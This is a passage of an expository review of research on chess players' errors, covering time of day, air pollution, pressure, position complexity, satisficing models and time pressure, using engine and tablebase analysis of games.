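People play chess online at all hours, so a researcher can compare the same player's moves in the morning and at night. In *Time to decide*, Leone, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2017) did this with games from the Free Internet Chess Server. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is There an Ideal Time of Day for Decision-Making?* describes the design. About 100 people who had each played at least 2,000 games answered questions about their sleep, their meals and whether they preferred mornings or evenings. The researchers scored their moves with Stockfish. For comparison, they also analysed the games of 14 computer programs that play regularly on the server, since a program's play should not depend on the time of day. The news story *You make more risky choices as the day wears on* (Bansal, 2016) puts the number of games at more than one million.

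The players moved more slowly and more accurately in the morning, then became faster and less accurate until the change levelled off early in the afternoon. Morning people and evening people showed the same pattern, although both groups played more games at the time of day they preferred. Jarrett (2016), in *Studying "fast chess" to see how decision making varies through the day*, reports that the slowing in the morning was more marked among morning people. But only 9 per cent of the players, or about nine individuals, were morning people, so the study is weak evidence of how they differ from the rest.

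These players depart further from the engine's choice later in the day, but fatigue may not be the reason. If it were, the change would probably continue into the evening instead of levelling off after lunch. The players' results did not suffer either, as their ratings rose and fell after games by about the same amount at every hour. These were two- and three-minute games, so the seconds saved by faster moves can make up for the lost accuracy. Leone and colleagues conclude that players do not simply get worse during the day, but change their approach from avoiding mistakes to pressing for a win.

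The steady results don't rule out an effect of fatigue, because two tired players can both play worse without either losing rating points. Opponents on an international server live in many time zones, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The engine scores avoid it because they don't depend on how well the opponent plays, and they show a loss of accuracy.

*When Do Chess Players Make the Most Mistakes?*, a blog post by a Lichess user, covers a much larger sample of over 100 million games played on the site in a single month. Errors were least frequent between 6:00 and 15:00 Universal Time and rose after 19:00. Despite the sample's size, this is not good evidence of fatigue, because the post pools everyone on the site and the players online in the evening may be weaker or choose faster games. Pooling also mixes time zones, and 19:00 Universal Time is early afternoon in New York.

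### Polluted air

The most careful study of a strain from outside the game concerns air pollution. Künn and colleagues placed sensors in a church hall where a chess club held a seven-round tournament each year from 2017 to 2019, with every round on a Monday at 6 p.m. They analyzed about 30,000 moves by 121 players over the 21 evenings. The players were mostly club-level, with an average rating of 1,685 and an average age of 53. The sensors recorded fine particles, which are small enough to pass through the lungs into the blood. Because the same people played in the same room at the same time of the week, the researchers could compare each player's moves on clean and polluted evenings.

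The researchers scored the moves with Stockfish, leaving out the first 14 of each game. Players chose a move that scored below the engine's in 43 per cent of positions, but most of these departures were minor. The researchers therefore focused on "meaningful errors", moves that the software marks as mistakes a player of that rating should have avoided. These made up 8 per cent of moves.

An increase of 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre raised the chance of a meaningful error by 2.1 percentage points, or about a quarter. The average evening had 27 micrograms, so an increase of 10 is ordinary variation. The effect was largest between moves 31 and 40, when players were running short of time. During those moves, the same increase added 3.2 percentage points to an error rate of 11.3 per cent, and players who chose a weaker move also lost about 20 per cent more by it.

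These estimates depend heavily on a few evenings. Pollution varied between evenings but hardly between players, so the 30,000 moves amount to only 21 separate readings. Künn and colleagues also had to estimate the effects of the year, the round, temperature, humidity, noise and carbon dioxide from those 21 evenings. The most polluted evening reached 70 micrograms, and the published averages imply that it accounts for about half the variance in the readings. They used a statistical method suited to small numbers of evenings, but no method can rule out that something else affected play on the most polluted one.

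For this reason, their second set of games matters more than the first. These games come from the Bundesliga, Germany's top league, and cover 102,755 moves by 473 players between 2003 and 2019. The average rating was 2,470, close to grandmaster level. The researchers had no sensors in the halls, so they relied on outdoor stations within ten kilometres, which measured somewhat larger particles. Ten more micrograms raised the chance of a meaningful error by 0.13 percentage points overall, an increase of about 5 per cent, and by 0.36 percentage points between moves 31 and 40, an increase of about 9 per cent. Both increases were much smaller than among the club players.

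Polluted days might also be days with heavy traffic, and a stressful journey may make a player perform worse. Künn and colleagues therefore used wind direction, which affects pollution but has no obvious connection with how stressful the journey was. For example, a hall west of a motorway gets dirtier air when the wind blows from the east. Using only the variation in pollution predicted by wind direction, they found slightly larger effects than before. They also repeated the analysis of the club tournaments with outdoor readings from up to two days before and after each round. The effect was largest for readings taken during the round, as expected if the air harms play at that moment. However, pollution changes slowly, and readings twelve hours apart were still closely related, so the timing is less precise than this suggests.

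Fine particles can inflame the lungs and the nervous system, and rested and tired players breathe them in alike. The study is therefore evidence about impaired thinking in general rather than fatigue. It shows that a modest strain can lead even strong players to make more harmful departures, and that the harm is greatest when time is short. Fatigue may work the same way, but the fatigue estimates for grandmasters don't support this, since the effect of move number on move quality did not clearly depend on how much time they had left.

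### Playing when a lot depends on the result

Choking means performing below one's ability because the result matters so much. It is hard to identify in professional chess because important games differ from ordinary ones in other ways too. The opponents are stronger, the players have prepared more thoroughly, and both may use up their time on difficult decisions, as happened before Sindarov's blunder in game nine of the 2026 title match. Strittmatter and colleagues describe grandmasters' worse play when short of time as consistent with choking under time pressure, but even a calm player would play worse with less time to calculate.

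In *Cognitive Performance in Competitive Environments*, González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta (2016) studied pressure without comparing important games with unimportant ones. They looked at matches in which two players alternate colours over an even number of games, so each has White equally often. Chance decides who has White in the first game. White has an advantage because it moves first. In the 1,982 games of the two-engine study, White won 28 per cent, Black won 16 per cent, and the rest were draws.

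The player who started the match with White won about 60% of the matches that produced a winner, and more when the two players were close in strength. If the chances in each game depended only on the players' skill and the colour of their pieces, that share would be about half, because the order of the colours would not affect the total score. González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta favour a psychological explanation. Whoever starts with White is more likely to take the lead, and the opponent then has to play under the strain of being behind. In a post for LSE Business Review (2018), Palacios-Huerta argued that such effects persist despite experience, competition and high stakes.

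The random draw rules out the possibility that better players get White first more often, but it does not rule out a strategic explanation. A player who leads a match can aim for draws, while a player who trails must eventually take risks to win a game. Even two players without nerves would change their style according to the score, and this could favour whoever is likely to lead first. The result is also weak evidence about the effect of stakes, because the player who starts with White and the player who starts with Black are competing for the same prize.

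The share of matches won also doesn't measure how often the trailing player departs from the engine's choice. A nervous player might depart by missing a good move, and a calm one by deliberately choosing a risky move they know is objectively weaker. To tell these apart, researchers would need to score the moves and check whether the weaker ones made the game harder for the opponent. Strittmatter and colleagues looked for emotional effects in their move data by testing whether players with White react differently from players with Black to being ahead or behind within a game. They found no clear difference, but their estimates were so imprecise that they could have missed a gap of about four percentage points. Their players also met a new opponent in every round, so nobody was trailing in a match.

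The opponent can also be a source of pressure. In *Do Not Fear Your Opponent* (2012), Fernandez Slezak and Sigman studied three-minute online games and found that players moved more slowly and more accurately against stronger opponents. Leone and colleagues later saw the same cautious style in the morning. These players improved by the usual engine measures, since they departed less from the best move. Yet Fernandez Slezak and Sigman call the change of strategy "suboptimal" in their subtitle. Players who take too long to find accurate moves can lose a three-minute game.

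Peter Backus and colleagues measured the quality of play in tournament games and found that women made more mistakes against men, while men played equally well against women and men, according to the abstract reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Gender, competition, and performance* (2023). This is evidence of social pressure rather than high stakes, since a point is worth the same against any opponent. Men also played on for longer before losing to women, which can distort a comparison of average errors because the extra moves come from lost positions, where pawn units mean little.

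## What does complexity do to the choice of move?

The difficulty of a position predicts mistakes better than the player's rating or the time on the clock does. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed this in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, using endgames with six pieces or fewer (five, according to Strittmatter and colleagues), where a tablebase gives the true result of every move. About 24.6 million positions came from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server, most of them very fast, and 880,000 came from international tournaments. The researchers left out lost positions because a player who is already losing cannot make the result worse.

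Their main measure of difficulty is blunder potential, the share of legal moves that worsen the result. If b of a position's n legal moves are blunders, its blunder potential is β = b/n, which is also how often someone choosing at random would blunder. Real players do far better than that. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The blunder rate is then

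β / (c − (c − 1)β).

This formula fits the amateurs best when c is about 15 and the tournament players best when c is about 100. When half the legal moves are blunders, it gives a blunder rate of about 6 per cent for the amateurs and 1 per cent for the tournament players. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates rise to about 38 and 8 per cent. Among the amateurs, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Even players rated 2,700 blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1,200 did at 0.3.

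To compare difficulty, skill and time as predictors of blunders, the researchers built a sample of amateur moves in which half were blunders, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Predictions based on blunder potential alone were right 73 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 75 per cent with a fuller description of the position, which included the opponent's chances of going wrong on the next move. Predictions based on the players' ratings were right 55 per cent of the time and those based on the time left 53 per cent, and adding ratings and time to the description of the position brought no improvement. The researchers also showed pairs of positions to 720 visitors to chess forums and asked them in which one White had blundered. The visitors were right 69 per cent of the time, and the program 79 per cent.

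Skill and time still matter more than these figures suggest. Blunder potential would predict even the errors of someone moving at random, because it counts the opportunities to go wrong without measuring how hard each one is to avoid. It also comes from the tablebase, which no player can consult during a game. When the researchers made separate predictions for each of 25 endgames that had produced more than 500 blunders, those based on the player's rating were correct in 62 per cent of cases, and those based on the time left on the clock in 54 per cent.

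### A model of choosing among complex moves

Some winning moves are much easier to recognise than others, but blunder potential treats all sound moves alike. Salant and Spenkuch therefore give each move its own complexity in *Complexity and Satisficing* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2024). In their model, the player has only an estimate of a move's true value. Better moves get higher estimates on average, but the estimates vary more for more complex moves.

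The player examines the moves one at a time in random order and plays the first whose estimate exceeds an aspiration level. If none does, the player plays the last move examined. Salant and Spenkuch assume that the aspiration level lies between the average estimate for a losing move and the average estimate for a winning one. Because estimates of complex moves scatter more widely, a complex winning move sometimes looks too poor to accept, and a complex losing move sometimes looks good enough. Players should therefore choose complex winning moves less often than simple winning moves, and complex losing moves more often than simple losing moves.

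Satisficing and maximising differ in how the complexity of one winning move affects how often the others are chosen. Suppose a position has three winning moves, A, B and C, each worth 10 on some scale, and the player's aspiration level is 8. The estimate of a simple move is equally likely to fall anywhere between 9 and 11. If all three moves are simple, a satisficer chooses each a third of the time. So does a maximiser, who estimates all three and plays the one with the highest estimate. Now suppose A becomes complex, so its estimate can fall anywhere between 6 and 14.

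The satisficer now rejects A a quarter of the time. It chooses A only when A comes first in the order and passes, which has probability 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. B and C share the rest equally, so each one's probability rises from 33.3 to 37.5 per cent.

The maximiser chooses A whenever its estimate of A is above 11, which happens with probability 3/8. With probability 1/4, the estimate falls between 9 and 11, and A then has the same one-in-three chance as the others. In total, the maximiser chooses A with probability 3/8 + 1/12 = 11/24, or 45.8 per cent. The probabilities of choosing B and C drop to 27.1 per cent each.

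When one winning move becomes more complex, a player who satisfices is therefore more likely to choose one of the other winning moves, while a player who maximises is less likely to. A maximiser plays the move with the highest estimate, and among equally good moves, the one whose estimates vary most will most often have the highest estimate.

### The test on online endgames

Salant and Spenkuch tested this prediction on 227 million decisions by about 237,000 experienced players in rated Lichess games from 2013 to 2020. Every position had six pieces or fewer, at least one winning move and at least one non-winning move. On average, players had 20.6 legal moves, of which 15.5 were winning, and they chose a non-winning move 6 per cent of the time. They went on to win the game 31 per cent of the time after a non-winning move, compared with 74 per cent after a winning one.

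To be sure of a move's result, a player would have to examine all the continuations that follow it, so Salant and Spenkuch equate a move's complexity with the size of that tree. The trees are too large to count, and they used two substitutes. Distance to mate is the number of single turns until checkmate if the winning side hurries and the losing side holds out as long as possible. The number of replies is how many legal moves the opponent has immediately afterwards. (Salant and Spenkuch call these depth and width, but this depth is not an engine's search depth.)

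They checked both measures in an experiment with 3,966 online players. Each participant saw up to 25 endgame positions with one legal move highlighted, and had between 5 and 45 seconds to say whether the move was winning, drawing or losing. Correct answers earned tickets in a prize draw. Participants misjudged 31 per cent of the winning and losing moves. Ten more turns to mate raised the error rate by 6.2 percentage points, and ten more replies raised it by 3.7 points. The evidence for the number of replies is weaker because, among participants who used Lichess, it had no clear effect when the researchers compared moves in the same position and adjusted for distance to mate.

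In the real games, players were less likely to choose complex winning moves. Each extra turn to mate lowered the chance that they chose a given winning move by 0.78 percentage points, from an average of 16.7 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation, about 18 turns, lowered it by 13.9 points. For losing moves, each extra turn raised the chance by 0.014 points, from an average of 0.47 per cent. Among winning moves at the same distance to mate, each extra reply lowered the chance by 0.34 points. The paper's text gives a drop of 3.9 points for an increase of one standard deviation, about five replies, but the estimate in its table implies 1.7.

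The decisive test also supported satisficing. When one winning move was a turn further from mate, the chance that players chose a different winning move rose by 1.5 percentage points, and an extra reply raised it by 0.54 points. Maximising predicts a fall in both cases. The 1.5-point rise can exceed the 0.78-point fall because this test leaves out positions with only one winning move. Both estimates stayed positive when Salant and Spenkuch restricted the sample to positions with ten legal moves or fewer, to slow games, or to positions where every winning move was complex.

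Salant and Spenkuch then repeated the test for each of the 61,337 players with at least 1,000 decisions. By either measure, the estimate was positive for more than 97 per cent of these players, and for more than 80 per cent they could reject the hypothesis that the player was maximising. A much smaller collection of international tournament games gave similar results. Of 20 estimates, 16 were statistically clear and had the same sign as in the online games, and the other four were too imprecise to tell.

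### Which maximisers does the test exclude?

The test rules out a large family of maximising models, including the standard ones in which people choose the option with the highest noisy estimate. This holds whether the player looks at every move or only some of them. The errors can take many forms, as long as they are symmetrical and large errors are no more common than small ones. But some plausible maximisers would violate the proof's assumptions.

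One assumption is that complexity does not affect which moves a player considers. But players might notice simple winning moves more readily, perhaps because they look at checks first and a check usually leaves few replies. They would then often miss a complex winning move and choose the other winning moves more often, even if they picked the best of the moves they noticed.

The proof also assumes that a move's average estimate depends only on its true value. A careful maximiser would trust a vague impression less than a clear one, and so would mark complex moves down. Suppose that a win is worth 1 and that, before looking, the player expects a typical move to be worth 0, give or take a standard deviation of 1. If the player's impression of a move is y, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of

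y / (1 + s²).

With two winning moves and s = 0.5 for both, the player chooses each half the time. If s rises to 1 for one of them, its average estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the player chooses the other move 68 per cent of the time. This player always picks the move with the higher estimate, yet still produces the pattern that Salant and Spenkuch attribute to satisficing. They say their model includes Bayesian updating, but their proof covers it only if the player marks down simple and complex moves equally. Their experiment does not show which explanation is right, because the error rates measure how often players misjudged complex moves, not whether complex winning moves looked worse to them on average.

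The tablebase counts all winning moves as equal, but a maximiser who makes mistakes may have good reason to prefer a win that is easy to carry out. Salant and Spenkuch address a related objection, that players may like to win quickly. Among winning moves at the same distance to mate, those that gave the opponent more replies led to slightly shorter games, because the opponent had more chances to choose a poor defence. A taste for quick wins therefore cannot explain why players avoided those moves. This does not rule out a preference for safer wins, since a shorter game is not necessarily a safer one.

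The results are strong evidence that players do not compare noisy estimates of all winning moves on equal terms, but weaker evidence that they stop at the first good move. Players also lose very little by stopping early in these positions, because nothing is better than a certain win. Half the decisions took about a second or less. In a middlegame with several playable moves, a player who stops at the first acceptable one may give up much more, and may have reason to search for longer.

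### Skill, time and the other moves available

*Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022), an earlier version of the study, also examined which players cope best with complexity. In comparable positions, titled players, from candidate master to grandmaster, had a mistake rate 0.8 percentage points lower than untitled players; the average rate was 6.0 per cent. The difference was very small when at least one winning move was within 30 turns of mate, and became substantial only when every winning move was further away. Longer time limits also reduced mistakes more among titled players than among untitled ones.

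This agrees with the tablebase results of Anderson and colleagues, who found that a higher rating cut the blunder rate by about the same proportion at every level of blunder potential. If a stronger player always blunders half as often as a weaker one, the gap between them is one percentage point in positions where the weaker player blunders 2 per cent of the time, and ten points where that rate is 20 per cent. Skill can therefore seem to matter little in easy positions and a lot in hard ones, even if it reduces blunders by the same proportion in both.

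The number of legal moves made almost no difference to the mistake rate once Salant and Spenkuch adjusted for the shares of winning, drawing and losing moves. But replacing one losing move with a drawing move raised the mistake rate by 0.84 percentage points, or 14 per cent, presumably because a drawing move is easier to mistake for a winning one. The first version of *Complexity and Choice* called this "composition complexity", meaning that a choice becomes harder as the wrong options become more like the right ones.

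### Moves that look good until the search goes deeper

Some losing moves look good until the search goes several turns ahead. The computer scientists Regan and Biswas (2015), in *Depth of Satisficing*, studied such moves by recording the engine's score for each move at every search depth. In their example, from the 2008 world championship match against Viswanathan Anand, Vladimir Kramnik captured on d4 with a knight on move 29, expecting to come out a pawn ahead. Stockfish 6 also scored the capture as good for Kramnik at depths 9 to 14. At depth 15, it found that Anand could move a knight to e3 five moves later, and Kramnik would then be unable to stop one of Anand's pawns. Anand played the knight move, and Kramnik resigned.

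Regan and Biswas call the last depth at which a mistaken move still looks best its "depth of satisficing", which was 14 for Kramnik's capture. From a set of more than a million moves played in tournaments between 2010 and 2014, they used those whose scores fell as the search deepened to calculate a typical depth for each rating level. This depth rose steadily with rating, from close to zero for novices to barely above 10 for the best players, so better players' mistakes take more search to expose. It was lower in moves 26 to 40, when players are often short of time, than in moves 9 to 25.

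Deep search can also reveal that a poor-looking move is the best one. Players rated about 2,700 found the best move 70 per cent of the time when its score changed little as the search deepened, but only 30 per cent of the time when its score rose sharply.

The depth of satisficing doesn't show that players satisfice, because a player who compared every move but could see only a limited distance ahead would make the same mistakes. An engine with a depth limit makes them too. At depth 12, Stockfish 6 would apparently also have captured on d4, the move that lost Kramnik the game. In that case, the two-engine method of Strittmatter and colleagues would have recorded no benchmark deviation there.

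### Grandmasters and an engine that also struggles

Strittmatter and colleagues measured a position's complexity by how long the strong engine took to reach depth 21. In their grandmaster games, this averaged 30 seconds, with a standard deviation of 24. Ten more seconds raised the rate of benchmark deviations by 2.8 percentage points. Better deviations rose by 1.2 points and worse ones by 1.5, so the balance moved only 0.3 points further in the engine's favour. When the researchers measured the size of the deviations on their compressed pawn scale, complexity had no clear effect on the average result.

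Complexity thus mainly makes grandmasters' moves vary more in quality relative to the equal-strength engine's. In complex positions, they more often find a better move than the engine does, but they also more often play a worse one, even though they think longer. Strittmatter and colleagues say in their introduction that complexity does not lead to "a systematic deterioration in performance", but they later write that it leads to worse performance. Relative to the engine, performance does deteriorate, but only very slightly.

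That says little about how well grandmasters handle complex positions, because the equal-strength engine probably plays worse in them too. Suppose that a grandmaster and the engine each err independently in 10 per cent of simple positions and 30 per cent of complex ones, and that every error loses the same amount. Better and worse deviations then both rise from 9 to 21 per cent, so the difference between them stays at zero even though the grandmaster errs three times as often. A tablebase would show the decline, because it is equally accurate in every position. This can explain why difficulty matters so much in the endgame studies and so little for the average quality of play in the two-engine study.

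The size of the effect also depends on the engine. With Komodo as the equal-strength engine, ten more seconds raised the rate of deviations by 1.0 point instead of 2.8, probably because Stockfish supplied the measure of complexity. Positions that take Stockfish a long time to search may be ones where its own shallow searches are especially unreliable, and another engine's searches need not be as unreliable in the same positions.

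### Why measures of complexity disagree

Strittmatter and colleagues also measured complexity by the evaluation gap, counting a position as more complex when the two best moves had similar scores. Better and worse deviations were again both more common in complex positions, and the balance between them hardly changed. But a small gap can mean that the exact best move is hard to find and that a serious mistake is also hard to make. If a player has five equally good moves and all the others are only slightly worse, the gap is zero, and the blunder potential may be zero too.

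The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. When the opponent has just captured a queen and only the recapture saves the game, the position is simple by the first measure because the gap is enormous, but very dangerous by the second because the blunder potential is close to 1. Anderson and colleagues considered that positions with a single sound move might be easy because that move can be obvious. On average, though, players blundered more often the more wrong moves there were. Obvious recaptures may be too rare in endgames with so few pieces to change the average.

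Measures based on the size of the tree don't account for what players have learned. Forcing checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king takes up to 16 moves, or 31 single turns, so by distance to mate it counts as more complex than the typical winning move in the Lichess data. But a club player who knows the method can do it with little calculation. A position with a much shorter win may be harder if the win depends on one unusual move. Engine search time has the same weakness, and it also depends on how well the program's shortcuts work in the position.

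Some difficulty depends on the player as well as the position. Anderson and colleagues found several common endgames in the online data in which skill made no difference, and several in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In their examples of stronger players doing worse, the player to move had a forced win and could not lose, so nobody had a reason to give up the win on purpose. Perhaps stronger players were following a rule that works in most similar endgames but fails in these. If so, knowing the rule made the positions harder, and no measure calculated from the board alone could have predicted that.

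## What does a shortage of time do to move quality?

Having less time makes any position harder to play, but how much harder depends on the way strong players find their moves. Hurrying should do little harm if they mostly recognise good moves from patterns seen in earlier games, but a lot if they rely on search, which means calculating what follows from each candidate move. Psychologists have therefore used fast chess since the 1980s to test what chess skill consists of.

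Work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in the 1940s gave reason to expect that a shortage of time would have a small effect on move quality. Gobet recounts in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that de Groot's world-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts, but found the promising ones much earlier. De Groot thought that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

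### How much strength masters keep when they hurry

In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, faced four to eight strong opponents at once. His opponents could think while he was at the other boards, but he had little time for each move. He performed at a rating of 2,646, compared with 2,750 in ordinary games. Gobet and Simon considered this a slight drop and concluded that Kasparov must have been relying mainly on recognition.

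Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, doubted that Kasparov would have called a loss of 100 points slight. It would have put him at about tenth in the world at the time, and at about 60th in 2007. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 2,646 will score only 35 per cent against one rated 2,750. The size of the drop is uncertain. Gobet added four more matches and gives a median performance of 2,682, with the middle half of the results spread over about 200 points.

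*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared players' ranks in blitz tournaments, with five minutes for the whole game, with their ranks by rating. Although the players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time, blitz results accounted for 64 to 81 per cent of the variance in the rating ranks, a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. Burns concluded that differences in skill depend largely on fast mental processes.

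But such a correlation compares players with one another, so it misses any decline they all share. If every player made twice as many errors in blitz, the ranking could stay the same. Players may also still calculate in blitz. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) describes a 2016 study in which Chang and Lane found that blitz players, especially strong ones, still spent considerable time on selected moves. Someone who calculates well in three minutes may also calculate well in ten seconds, and this alone would make blitz results resemble slow ones.

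### Counting serious errors

In 2003, Chabris and Hearst published a count of errors, a measure that can show a decline even when all the players get worse together. They compared rapid games between top grandmasters, from six years of a tournament in Monaco, with slow games between the same players. A move counted as a blunder if a chess program scored it at least 1.5 pawns below the program's own choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones, and the rapid blunders were also larger, by about half a pawn on average. Chabris and Hearst called the decline substantial.

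Gobet replied that the same numbers could support the opposite view. The rate of blunders rose by 36.5 per cent, but this meant only about 0.18 more blunders per 100 moves. Players had less than 30 seconds per move in the rapid games, by Gobet's account, and about three minutes in the slow ones. If skill depended mainly on search, he argued, cutting the time by a factor of more than six should have done more damage. (Vidulich and Tsang put the rapid games at about a minute per move, which would make the cut only threefold.)

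Gobet overestimates how much depth a searcher loses with less time. A program that examines all 30 or so legal moves at every turn needs 30 times as long to look one turn further ahead. With a sixth of the time, it would lose only about half a turn of depth, so even a player who did nothing but search might play only a little worse. Gobet's stronger objection is that Chabris and Hearst's statistical test treated blunders as independent, when one blunder can make another more likely and a few players may have made most of the blunders.

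Blunder counts also depend on the engine and the period. In *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) checked the same rapid games with a newer engine, Rybka 3, and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves, compared with 5.84 in rapid games from the Monaco tournaments of 2002 to 2007. That difference of 1.37 is not much smaller than the 1.83 that Chabris and Hearst found between slow and rapid play.

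Jeremic and colleagues suggest that grandmasters had become better at rapid chess because the World Chess Federation shortened the time limits of most tournaments from 2000 onwards. If so, practice can reduce the harm that hurrying does to move quality. But the average rating of the Monaco players also rose, from 2,634 in 1993 to 2,730 in 2007, so they may have been better players overall. Jeremic and colleagues think the higher ratings mostly reflect a general rise among leading players.

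### How a small loss of strength can go with many more errors

Serious errors are so rare among grandmasters that a large percentage increase has little effect on their results. The rapid games in Monaco from 1993 to 1998 lasted 49 moves on average, so an extra 1.83 blunders per 1,000 moves means one more blunder per player every 11 games. If each extra blunder turns a draw into a loss, it loses the player half a point. A hurried player would then score about 45.5 per cent instead of 50 against an equally strong opponent who had plenty of time, a drop of about 31 rating points by the Elo formula. If both players have to hurry, each still scores 50 per cent on average.

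The true loss of quality is probably larger, because this calculation leaves out errors of less than 1.5 pawns. Gobet notes that top players lose more games through an accumulation of small errors than through blunders. Vidulich and Tsang therefore counted every move that scored even slightly below the engine's choice. They studied 20 grandmasters who played both a slow and a blitz tournament at Wijk aan Zee in 1998 or 1999. The players had an average of three minutes per move in the slow games and 7.5 seconds in the blitz games. The researchers matched 104 pairs of games, each pair between the same two opponents, and scored the moves with the engine Fritz 9.

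| | Slow games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Moves scoring below the engine's choice | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of those losses, in pawn units | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss over all moves | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Average loss by winners | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Average loss by losers | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Average loss by White in drawn games | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Average loss by Black in drawn games | 0.08 | 0.25 |

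The average loss per move nearly doubled in blitz, and 18 of the 20 grandmasters lost more per move than in the slow games. Yet the gap between losers and winners hardly changed, at 0.24 pawns in slow games and 0.28 in blitz. Winners gave away about twice as much per move in blitz, but they could still win because their opponents also gave away more. This is why blitz results can resemble slow ones even though the play is worse.

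A few enormous blunders may account for much of the increase in pawn units, especially since blitz players have more reason to play on in a lost position, as the opponent may run out of time. The share of moves worse than the engine's choice is less sensitive to such blunders, and it still rose by about a third. Fritz 9 dates from 2005 and is much weaker than a current engine, so it will have evaluated some small differences wrongly, but the same engine scored both tournaments.

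Vidulich and Tsang conclude that fast intuition cannot be the main basis of expertise. Their results show that masters play worse with less time, but Gobet expects this too, because a player then has less opportunity both to recognise patterns and to calculate. Neither side said in advance how large a decline would count against its theory, so the data on fast games cannot settle how much of chess skill is recognition.

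### Does having to hurry hurt weaker players more?

If strong players rely more on recognition than weaker ones do, the quality of their moves should drop less when time is short. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall tested this in 1988 with three masters and three class B players, who are ordinary club players. Each group played blitz games and slower games that allowed 90 minutes for 40 moves, and grandmasters judged the quality of the moves. The club players' moves were worse in blitz, while the masters' moves seemed unaffected.

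The sample was tiny, and the grandmasters' judgements did not distinguish the masters from the club players in the slower games. Based on the two groups' ratings, the masters would be expected to win almost every game against the club players. If the grandmasters missed so large a difference, they could easily have missed a decline in the masters' play too.

Van Harreveld and colleagues instead used game results from an online chess server and from world championship matches. In both sets of games, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as time limits became shorter. If time pressure hurt weaker players more, the stronger player should have won more often in fast games, and ratings should have predicted the results better. The researchers concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important to strong players as to weak ones.

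But fast games may also involve more luck. Suppose the stronger of two players scores 75 per cent in slow games. In blitz, suppose accidents such as hand slips or a clock running out decide a quarter of the games and are equally likely to hurt either player. The stronger player's score falls to about 69 per cent (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.50), even if neither player's skill has changed. Burns also expected shorter time limits to narrow the differences between players, though less so at higher levels, and his tournaments supported both predictions. The results of fast games therefore don't show which players lose more of their skill.

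### When the clock runs low within a game

Games at different speeds also differ in other ways, such as how much risk the players take. Strittmatter and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing moves within the same slow game. The grandmasters had 40 minutes left on average, with a standard deviation of 32 minutes, so an extra hour is a large difference. The table shows how an extra hour changes the rates of benchmark deviations, in percentage points. The figure in brackets can't be distinguished from zero.

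| Effect of one more hour on the clock | Any deviation | Better | Worse | Better minus worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +1.4 | +3.9 | −2.5 | +6.4 |
| With decision time held constant | −8.9 | (+0.6) | −9.4 | +10.0 |

In the main estimate, players with more time improve on the equal-strength engine's move more often and fall short of it less often. These changes partly cancel out, so the total rate of deviation rises by only 1.4 points. That increase is only marginally significant, and when Komodo replaces Stockfish as the equal-strength engine, it becomes a decrease of 0.3 points that is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on quality is much more robust. One more hour improves the balance of better over worse deviations by 5.0 points with Komodo, and by 6.9 points when the researchers leave out positions scored exactly 0.00.

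Strittmatter and colleagues write in their introduction that having less time leads to "more frequent deviations and worse performance". Their main estimates support the claim about performance but not the one about frequency. When they present those estimates, they say that players deviate more often with more time.

Deviations do become more frequent as time runs out once the researchers hold decision time constant. This changes the estimate because players with more time also think longer. An extra hour on the clock goes with 4.71 more minutes spent on the move, and each extra minute goes with 2.17 more percentage points of benchmark deviations, probably because players think longest about the hardest positions. Adding this indirect effect to the estimate with decision time held constant gives the main estimate:

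−8.86 + 4.71 × 2.17 = +1.36.

The main estimate better measures the effect of a shortage of time, because a shortage does harm partly by making players hurry, and holding decision time constant removes that part of the effect. Holding it constant also leads to odd comparisons. Suppose two players each spend three minutes on a move, and one has 90 minutes left afterwards while the other has ten. The second player has spent nearly a quarter of the available time on one move, which players usually do only in critical positions. The second position is therefore probably harder, and its difficulty may cause some of the extra deviations that are counted as an effect of the clock when decision time is held constant.

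Even the main estimate probably overstates the harm somewhat. Players often run short of time because the game has been difficult, and a difficult game tends to stay difficult. Adjusting for the engine's search time only partly corrects for this.

Complexity hurts move quality more when players are short of time. When a player has almost no time left, ten more seconds of engine search time, the measure of complexity, worsens the balance of better over worse deviations by 0.7 percentage points. With an hour left, the effect is about 0.1 points. This fits the idea that grandmasters can handle complicated positions as long as they have time to calculate.

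The same data give conflicting evidence on whether a shortage of time hurts stronger players less. In one version of the analysis, the benefit of an extra hour falls by 1.8 points for each additional 100 rating points. That is more than a quarter of the average effect, but the estimate is only marginally significant. When the researchers analysed two rating bands separately, an extra hour improved the balance by 6.4 points for players rated 2,400 to 2,600 and by 6.5 points for those rated 2,600 to 2,800. If stronger players depended less on the clock, the benefit should have been smaller in the higher band.

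*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026) also links greater time pressure to shorter decision times and lower decision quality.

### The last moves before extra time

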